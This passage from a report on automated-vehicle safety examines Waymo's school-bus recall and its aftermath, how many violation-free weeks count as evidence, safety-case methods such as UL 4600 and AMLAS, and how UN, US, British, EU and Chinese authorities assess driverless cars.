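The evaluator should keep the old set of scenarios only to check whether earlier faults have returned. A separate group can hold back a second set and tell developers the number of failures in each class without showing them the scenarios. Even that set becomes less useful as a test if developers get results from it before every release, so the group needs to generate new variants regularly.

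### Waymo's school-bus recall

US school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from the side, and every state requires other traffic to stop for them. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo vehicles driving past extended stop arms between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras on Austin's buses recorded 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

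NHTSA began its school-bus investigation on 17 October after a video from Atlanta. The vehicle in the video had come out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it and turned left around it.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces one fault to driverless software released on 20 August. The system has features that keep the vehicle from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a vehicle that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

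This is both a case of conflicting objectives and a regression between components, because a change to prediction made an older feature misfire. Waymo doesn't say whether that change involved retraining.

A test that ended when the vehicle stopped for the school bus would have missed the fault. The bus has to stay long enough for the system to treat it as an obstruction, and the vehicle should pass the test only if it remains stopped until the bus's lights go off and its stop arm folds in.

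A staged release could easily have missed the fault too. Waymo had deployed the August release broadly by mid-September, and the first event it later linked to the fault came on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. It does not say what share of the fleet used the release before broad deployment. If 5% had used it for the four weeks before, the expected number of citations in that time would have been about 0.3, with a 70% chance of none.

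During October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events and identified the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo validated it, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The update stops the system from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and includes other improvements to behaviour around school buses. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles and reported no collisions related to the fault.

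At least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among the 12 citations, and Atlanta's earliest cases came months before the August release. Either Waymo had not finished linking incidents to causes, or its vehicles were also passing school buses for other reasons. If there were other reasons, violations would continue even if the hotfix worked perfectly.

### What happened after the update

Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, wrote to Waymo on 20 November that Waymo's vehicles were averaging 1.5 violations a week. Five had occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which reassured the district that updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo stop driving around the times when buses run, about eight hours each school day.

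Those five violations are weak evidence against the hotfix. All 19 violations happened by 14 November, while Waymo was still installing the hotfix, so some or all of the vehicles may have had the old software. An evaluator needs the software version for each incident, which NHTSA (2025) requested in December. The five violations are better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early.

This explanation cannot account for later incidents. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district as reporting a 20th citation as of 1 December. The district also told CBS that Waymo had refused to stop operating during the requested hours.

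In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two vehicles and collected data for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed. One was on 19 December, when a Waymo vehicle appeared to slow without stopping as an adult and a child crossed in front of it (The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026)).

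By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, and by late January Atlanta's count had risen from six to nine. The NTSB, which had begun its own investigation, later added an incident from 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, 2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Opening the query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

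### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At least one of the later violations had a cause that the recall did not mention. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin met an oncoming school bus on a road with two through-lanes in each direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo vehicle was the first to stop.

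The vehicle then contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice. The prompt read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle set off and passed the bus while the bus's arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered, and nobody crashed.

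The driving software had stopped correctly, so a simulation without the human helper might have recorded a pass. Safety also depends on the helper, the video link, the wording of the question and the rule for acting on the answer. Forty days before this incident, NHTSA had asked about the helper's role and the criteria for letting a vehicle proceed.

Even a small error rate among helpers can matter. If a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week, asks for help at 20% of them and gets a wrong "No" to 1% of those requests, helpers will send an average of two vehicles a week past a stopped bus. That is more than Austin's rate in the autumn of 2025.

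The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or described what the agent could see, so the agent may have made a careless mistake or had a poor view. If a lorry or low sun hides the lights from the vehicle's cameras, an agent watching the same video can't see them either, so the agent isn't a fully independent check.

### How many clear weeks are enough

Suppose a fix changes nothing and violations continue at random at an average of 1.5 a week. The chance of a week without violations is e^(−1.5), or 22%, and the chance of two such weeks in a row is e^(−3), or 5%. Two weeks without violations are therefore reasonable evidence that something has improved.

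Two weeks without a recurrence are poor evidence that the problem has gone. If the fix only halved the rate, to 0.75 a week, two clear weeks would still occur 22% of the time. Four clear weeks would occur 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, ruling out a rate as high as a tenth of the original takes 20 clear weeks.

These have to be school weeks, because vehicles don't encounter stopped school buses when no buses are running. A fix completed on 8 December would leave two school weeks before a two-week Christmas holiday. The two-week test would end as the holiday began, and the four-week test would last until mid-January. If the developer releases a change during the holiday that affects how the vehicle behaves around buses, the count has to start again.

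Reports also arrive late. Austin's letter of 20 November mentions three violations that the district had learned of since the 18th, all of which happened on or before the 14th. An evaluator who concluded on the Monday after the 14th that there had been no violations that week might have been wrong.

The violation counts from Austin cover too few weeks to prove Waymo's claim of "material improvement" or to show that the update achieved nothing. If schools closed for a week at Thanksgiving and two at Christmas, there were about five school weeks between the completed update and mid-January. At the old rate, the district would have recorded about eight violations in that time. It recorded five, or four according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Even if the rate had not changed, chance would produce a count that low 10 to 20% of the time.

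The longer record is more favourable to Waymo. There were roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November 2026, excluding the summer holiday. If Waymo received no citations in that time, and bus cameras and citation practice stayed the same, its rate in Austin is probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the original. This improvement would not show which software change was responsible, since Waymo had many months to make others. The estimate also relies on Waymo's own statement about citations, which leaves out violations that no camera recorded.

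NHTSA found that most incidents came after the fix, but the rate could still have fallen. For example, if there were 30 incidents in the 10 school weeks before a fix and 40 in the 30 weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the rate fell from 3 a week to 1.3. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency's filing marks the total as confidential, so the public cannot calculate Waymo's rates. Most of the incidents that schools in Austin and Atlanta made public came before the fix, so NHTSA either knows of others or counts them differently.

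Violations per stopped bus is the better measure, and it also accounts for a growing fleet. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its vehicles handle thousands of school-bus encounters safely every week, but Waymo has not published an exact number. If its Austin vehicles met 500 stopped buses a week, 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a vehicle would have a 74% chance of passing all of 100 test approaches to a parked bus. A few hours of testing in a car park can supply useful training data, but it can't show that a fault this rare has been fixed.

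According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Peña also said in December that the November updates had made the vehicles better than human drivers around school buses. This may be true, and Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. But checking the claim requires the same missing data, the number of times each group encountered a stopped school bus. Even if the vehicles illegally pass buses less often than people do, each pass still breaks the law.

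### What a fix has to show

The developer has to show that it found the cause. For the school-bus fault, engineers can replay every recorded violation with the old software and check whether the system calculated that it was impeding the bus. They then change only that calculation and run the replays again. If the vehicle remains stopped in 12 of 19 replays, the explanation holds for those 12, and the other seven need a different explanation and fix. Because Waymo's update included other improvements, engineers need to test the hotfix by itself as well as in the full release.

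The vehicle also has to pass variants of the test that the developers did not use. The table lists what a set of school-bus tests should vary.

| Feature | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Signals | Lights only, lights and stop arm, one arm hidden, arm folding in |
| Approach | From behind, oncoming, from a side street |
| Other traffic | None, cars driving past the bus, an ambulance waiting behind |
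| Children | Out of sight, crossing, stepping out from in front of the bus |
| Length of stop | From 10 seconds to three minutes |
| Remote assistant | Correct answer, wrong answer, late answer, no answer |

The team should keep some values for the test and not use them at all during development. With seven buses from different manufacturers, for example, it could train on five and test on the other two. The team should pay particular attention to cars driving past the bus, because a model trained to imitate other drivers may follow them. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, most of which will have to be simulated.

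The fix must not cause harm in other situations. A vehicle that is now less likely to clear the way might block an ambulance, or stay in front of a bus that has switched off its lights and is ready to leave. The evaluator should compare the old and new versions on scenes with fire engines, public buses and parked school buses, and count both needless waits and unsafe movements.

The evaluator should also test the human helpers. Recorded scenes can be inserted into their normal work, with the usual video quality and time pressure. The evaluator can then count wrong "No" answers separately from wrong "Yes" answers, because a wrong "Yes" delays traffic, while a wrong "No" can send the vehicle towards a child. The evaluator should also deliberately give the vehicle a wrong "No" while its own cameras can clearly see the stop arm. A safely designed vehicle would stay where it is and ask someone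 else.

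## The safety case and the authorities who judge it

A safety case connects test results, simulation studies and crash records in one argument, because this evidence does not settle a decision by itself. The developer states a claim about the vehicle, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence is enough. Someone outside the development team then has to judge whether the argument holds.

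### A safety case for left turns

In an unprotected left turn, a vehicle crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Suppose a developer claims that one software version has at most one injury crash per 10 million of these turns on roads up to 45 mph. The turn takes 4 seconds and the developer wants 2 seconds to spare, so the vehicle needs a gap of 6 seconds. An oncoming car at 45 mph covers 121 metres in that time, so the vehicle has to detect cars at least that far away.

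| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects oncoming traffic at 121 metres | Recorded drives in all light and weather within the ODD, with labels from a separate source | Nothing blocks the view |
| It turns only into gaps of 6 seconds or more | Closed-loop tests that vary speed, gap and road grip | Oncoming cars keep to 45 mph |
| It does not stop in the oncoming lane for a pedestrian on the far side | Closed-loop and track tests with pedestrians who step out late | The test pedestrians move like real ones |
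| Injury crashes stay below one per 10 million turns | Simulation weighted by how often each situation occurs, checked against track and road results | The simulator's errors are known for left turns |
| The developer will notice if any of this stops being true | Weekly counts of short gaps and hard braking during turns | The vehicle's logs capture these events |

Road driving alone cannot show that a version meets the crash limit. If 3,000 vehicles each make ten such turns a day, the rule of three requires 1,000 days without an injury crash. A version in service for 11 weeks would make about 2.3 million turns, which even with no injury crashes could only show a rate below 13 per 10 million. The developer therefore has to rely on simulation, and much of the argument depends on the assumption about the simulator's errors.

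The safety margin also depends on the assumed speed of oncoming cars. A car at 60 mph covers 121 metres in 4.5 seconds, which leaves half a second to spare instead of 2 seconds. The developer could measure real speeds at the junctions on its routes and set a longer detection distance where people drive faster.

A defeater is an objection that would make the claim false even if all the evidence is accurate. In this case, an oncoming lorry waiting to turn left could hide the lane beside it. If the vehicle can see only 60 metres of that lane, a motorcycle at 45 mph could arrive 3 seconds after coming into view, before the vehicle has finished its turn. The detection tests would not reveal this, because they measured how well the system detects vehicles in view.

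To answer the objection, the developer needs to add a sub-claim that the vehicle treats the hidden part of the lane as possibly occupied and creeps forward until it can see far enough. That sub-claim needs its own closed-loop tests. If the vehicle fails them, the developer can route it away from such junctions until a software change solves the problem.

An argument with many parts is also weaker than any one of them. If the five sub-claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

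### What UL 4600, AMLAS and Waymo's approach require

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the US standards body UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, such as sensor faults, training data, maintenance and the people who support the vehicle remotely. A developer that leaves out a topic must explain why it does not apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim has stopped being true, such as the weekly count of short gaps in the left-turn case. It does not set a pass rate or a required number of test miles.

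Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, has written with Widen about what the main claim of a safety case should be. They argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet several criteria at once, including conforming to industry safety standards and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A case based only on a low average crash rate would not show that the vehicle meets them all.

AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, covers a single machine-learning component. For the part of the system that detects oncoming vehicles, its six stages would work like this:

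1. The team defines what the detector has to do for the vehicle to turn safely.
2. It turns this into a requirement that a model can meet or fail, such as reporting any vehicle within 121 metres in at least four of every five frames.
3. It specifies the training and test data, and argues that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. It trains the model and records the reasons for its design choices.
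5. A separate team verifies the model on data that the developers have not used.
6. The team installs the model in the vehicle and checks that it still meets the requirement there.

Each stage of AMLAS produces one part of the argument. AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole vehicle, so another part of the safety case has to justify those requirements.

Waymo published its approach to the safety case in 2023. The main claim is that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and hazards are sorted into three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its day-to-day operation. For each kind of hazard, Waymo distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that the vehicle meets the criterion. In the left-turn case, the criterion is one injury crash per 10 million turns, and a target for road evidence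 would be 30 million turns without such a crash. Waymo has published this method but not the full safety case, so outsiders cannot check which claims its recalls for floods and school buses contradicted.

### The gap a learned component leaves

If engineers write the 6-second rule by hand, a reviewer can read the code and confirm that it compares every measured gap with 6 seconds. A learned policy contains no such code, so the developer has to test a sample of turns and argue that the model behaves the same way in the rest.

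Part of this gap is statistical. A detector that finds all 10,000 oncoming vehicles in a test could still have a true miss rate of 3 in 10,000. For a fleet that makes 30,000 turns a day, that would mean up to nine missed vehicles daily, even if each turn involves only one oncoming vehicle.

The rest of the gap is harder to measure, because the 10,000 vehicles may not include the kind the model misses. AMLAS calls for an argument that the data are complete, but nobody can list every way an oncoming vehicle might look.

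A separate rule can reduce the risk by blocking any turn into a traffic gap shorter than 6 seconds, whatever the learned planner proposes. But the rule relies on the perception system to measure the gap, so it does not help if that system misses a motorcycle.

A pure end-to-end model has no detector to which the developer can apply the 121-metre requirement. Japan raised end-to-end systems with the UN working group on automated driving in October 2026. In its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan said it is difficult to see how the model decides, reproduce its behaviour and find the root cause of a crash. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and then consider whether these systems need their own requirements.

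### Criticisms and replies

Developers choose which evidence goes into a safety case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find support for that conclusion, and that they should look for ways it is unsafe. Recording defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) and requiring the developer to include failed tests both help counter this bias. The strongest remedy is to let the assessor choose some of the tests.

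Developers also often pay their assessors. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, includes a check on whether "competent and qualified independent auditors" have passed the safety case. But an auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Many industries accept this arrangement because few public authorities could afford enough specialists. An authority can reduce the conflict of interest by appointing the assessor itself and charging the developer for the work.

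Another criticism is that a safety claim can be too vague to refute. The UN rules compare an automated vehicle with a competent and careful human driver. William Wallace of the US group Consumer Reports responded that the comparison needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria", according to Collision Repair Mag. A claim of no more than one injury crash per 10 million turns is at least specific enough for an assessor to refute.

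The European Commission has tested indicators that might give earlier warning, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 driving study. Given one moment from a crash and one from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identifies the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. These figures describe human drivers, not automated vehicles.

There is little evidence on whether safety cases catch faults. The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. The review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and more practical. One disaster cannot show how often safety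 cases fail, and no published study appears to have compared automated vehicles developed with and without one.

### The 2026 UN regulations

Two UN instruments, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, now put the safety case at the centre of regulation. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted both on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Both require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

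The manufacturer has four main duties.

A **safety management system** is the set of processes a company uses to find hazards, decide who can approve a release and respond to incidents. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that auditors must check it and that it must cover the driving system's whole life. For the school-bus fault, an auditor might ask how long it took Waymo's safety committee to learn of a rise in violations. Such an audit examines the company, so a well-run company could pass and still release a vehicle that turns left unsafely.

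In the safety case, the manufacturer documents its claims, arguments and evidence. One proposal for the accompanying guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists four ways to assess coverage: by the operating environment, the driving skills needed, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. According to the proposal, none of these is enough alone.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing, and the simulator has to meet the credibility requirements described earlier. The assessor can also run confirmatory tests, choosing scenarios from the system's description, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. In the left-turn case, an assessor could put the lorry in the opposite lane and send a motorcycle past it. Under the draft guidance, the manufacturer should find the root cause of any crash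 during testing and, if the driving system contributed, show before approval that it has fixed the problem.

Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer has to monitor the fleet and report specified events, and each vehicle needs a data recorder. SAE International proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity within the operational design domain (ODD) justify calling it one. Under that wording, a manufacturer could argue that passing a school bus without hitting anyone is a minor matter, so the authority also needs to consider the harm that could have resulted.

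Japan's co-chair of the working group explained that the regulations rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass-fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A fixed list of tests would be easier to apply, but developers could tune a learned model to it. The more flexible approach could lead two authorities to judge the same evidence differently.

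Some subjects, including remote assistance, were left for later work, although the wrong answer from a remote assistant in Austin shows how much remote assistance can matter. In October 2026 the UK proposed agreeing on terms for remote support and possibly adding requirements for what the vehicle does when that support does not arrive. The European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

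### Who is bound, and when

The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation becomes binding after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement object. It will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in roughly a month.

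Countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals, so a developer could apply to one authority and sell the vehicle in many countries. The quality of one authority's assessment therefore matters in every country that applies the regulation. When Switzerland asked during the drafting whether the requirements for an authority's competence also covered authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere, the UK's representative explained that they cover only the authority that grants it.

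Global Technical Regulation 26 works differently because it falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, which are not in the 1958 agreement. A country that voted for the regulation must start its process for considering it as national law, but does not have to adopt it. NHTSA, the US agency, asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* how its position on the draft could relate to future domestic action. The regulation does not by itself require a US developer to submit a safety case.

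### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and the government checks afterwards. The standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None sets a level of driving skill for an automated system, so a manufacturer can certify a driverless car without giving NHTSA any evidence of how it handles left turns.

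NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) defended the agency's reliance on voluntary guidance partly by predicting that automated vehicles would probably stay in testing and development for at least several more years. Driverless fleets now cover millions of miles a week, but the approach is still voluntary. NHTSA began updating its guidance in July 2026 and is taking comments until July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, work zones and remote assistance.

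The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, shows how self-certification works. It has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began using it commercially in Austin on 3 September 2026 and told NHTSA that the car met every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind the certification and whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to the car.

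A week later NHTSA issued a Special Order with 21 requests that Tesla must answer under oath. One concerns FMVSS 135, which states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) notes that the agency had previously said a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle without a foot control. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla attached controls to certify the car and then removed them. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven* reports that failure to answer fully can bring penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million.

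Tesla asked NHTSA for eight more weeks to reply and got until 30 October. It replied, but its public letter contains only one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether Tesla must release a public version of its reply. By early November, NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab breaks any standard, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*.

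Tesla can reasonably argue that a foot brake has no purpose in a car without a driver, and NHTSA is rewriting several of these standards. But NHTSA emphasises that the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. The fleet has grown during the audit. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports 573 cars registered in Texas in late October and 773 on 17 November, though some may not be carrying passengers.

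NHTSA's decision about the brake pedal will provide little evidence of how well the Cybercab drives. Whether a car meets these equipment standards doesn't determine how well it judges oncoming traffic or turns left.

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox took the other legal route and applied for an exemption. To grant one on the basis Zoox used, NHTSA has to consider whether the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. It must also publish the application and let the public comment. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* reports that Zoox began commercial service under its exemption in July 2026. This route gives the agency and the public more to examine before deployment, but it took Zoox nearly a year and limits a manufacturer to selling 2,500 exempted vehicles a year.

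### What NHTSA can do after deployment

NHTSA can seek a recall if a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even if the vehicle meets every standard. The agency's evidence comes from crash reports, complaints, investigations and petitions for an investigation, which anyone can file. On 23 September 2026 it received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

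The agency can also check whether an earlier remedy worked, as it is doing with Waymo's school-bus recall. These powers have forced changes to fleets already on the road, and the agency's evidence comes from real traffic. But the process is slow. The investigation of Tesla's cameras in glare and fog began in October 2024 and was apparently still open two years later.

Late crash reports delay the authorities' response. NHTSA opened an audit query after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers about 100 million miles in six months, so a serious fault could recur many times before the agency receives the first crash report.

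States control how vehicles operate on their roads, so California could ban Waymo from its freeways. A state can therefore demand evidence that the federal government does not, but a developer may start in a state that requires less.

### Britain, the EU and China

British law sets the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers. Before Parliament adopted this standard, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales compared it with two alternatives, a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident and one who is safer than the average human. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* also covers overall improvement in road safety, so a British safety case may have to address both individual behaviour and the effect on total harm.

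*AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, separates approval of the vehicle from approval of its use in a particular environment. It also proposes giving the regulator a summary, called a safety case report, because the full safety case may be impractical to scrutinise. The summary could leave out, for example, the assumption that nothing blocks the view at a left turn, so the regulator should be able to demand any part of the full case and the test data behind it.

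The EU already has rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. They set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers those scenarios, which gives the developer less freedom to choose easy tests. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that her country's regulation builds on the draft global rules, with additional and more detailed provisions. A developer that sells in China may therefore need specific test results that it could choose whether to include in a UN safety case.

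### What each authority can see before deployment

| Authority | Evidence available before deployment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval authority under UN Regulation 185 | Management-system audit, safety case, test results and its own confirmatory tests | Depends on the assessor's skill, and other countries accept the result |
| EU approval authority under existing EU rules | Safety concept, scenario results and validation of virtual tools | Set scenarios may omit unusual combinations |
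| British regulator, under HORIBA MIRA's proposal | A report on the safety case | May omit weak assumptions |
| Chinese authority | Evidence based on the draft global rules, plus more detailed national requirements | A model can be tuned to detailed tests |
| NHTSA, with self-certification | The manufacturer's certification that the vehicle meets equipment standards | No required evidence of driving behaviour |
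| NHTSA, with an exemption | An application arguing that the vehicle is safe enough overall, with public comments | Applies only to vehicles that do not meet a standard |

An assessor under Regulation 185 could find the hidden-motorcycle problem by reading and testing the assumptions in the left-turn case, but could also miss it, as the Nimrod's reviewers missed its fuel hazard. NHTSA would probably learn of the problem only after a crash, a complaint or a video. But US rules also let Waymo build up the 271 million driverless miles that are now the best public evidence on any automated fleet. An authority that required such a record before approval would never have received one.
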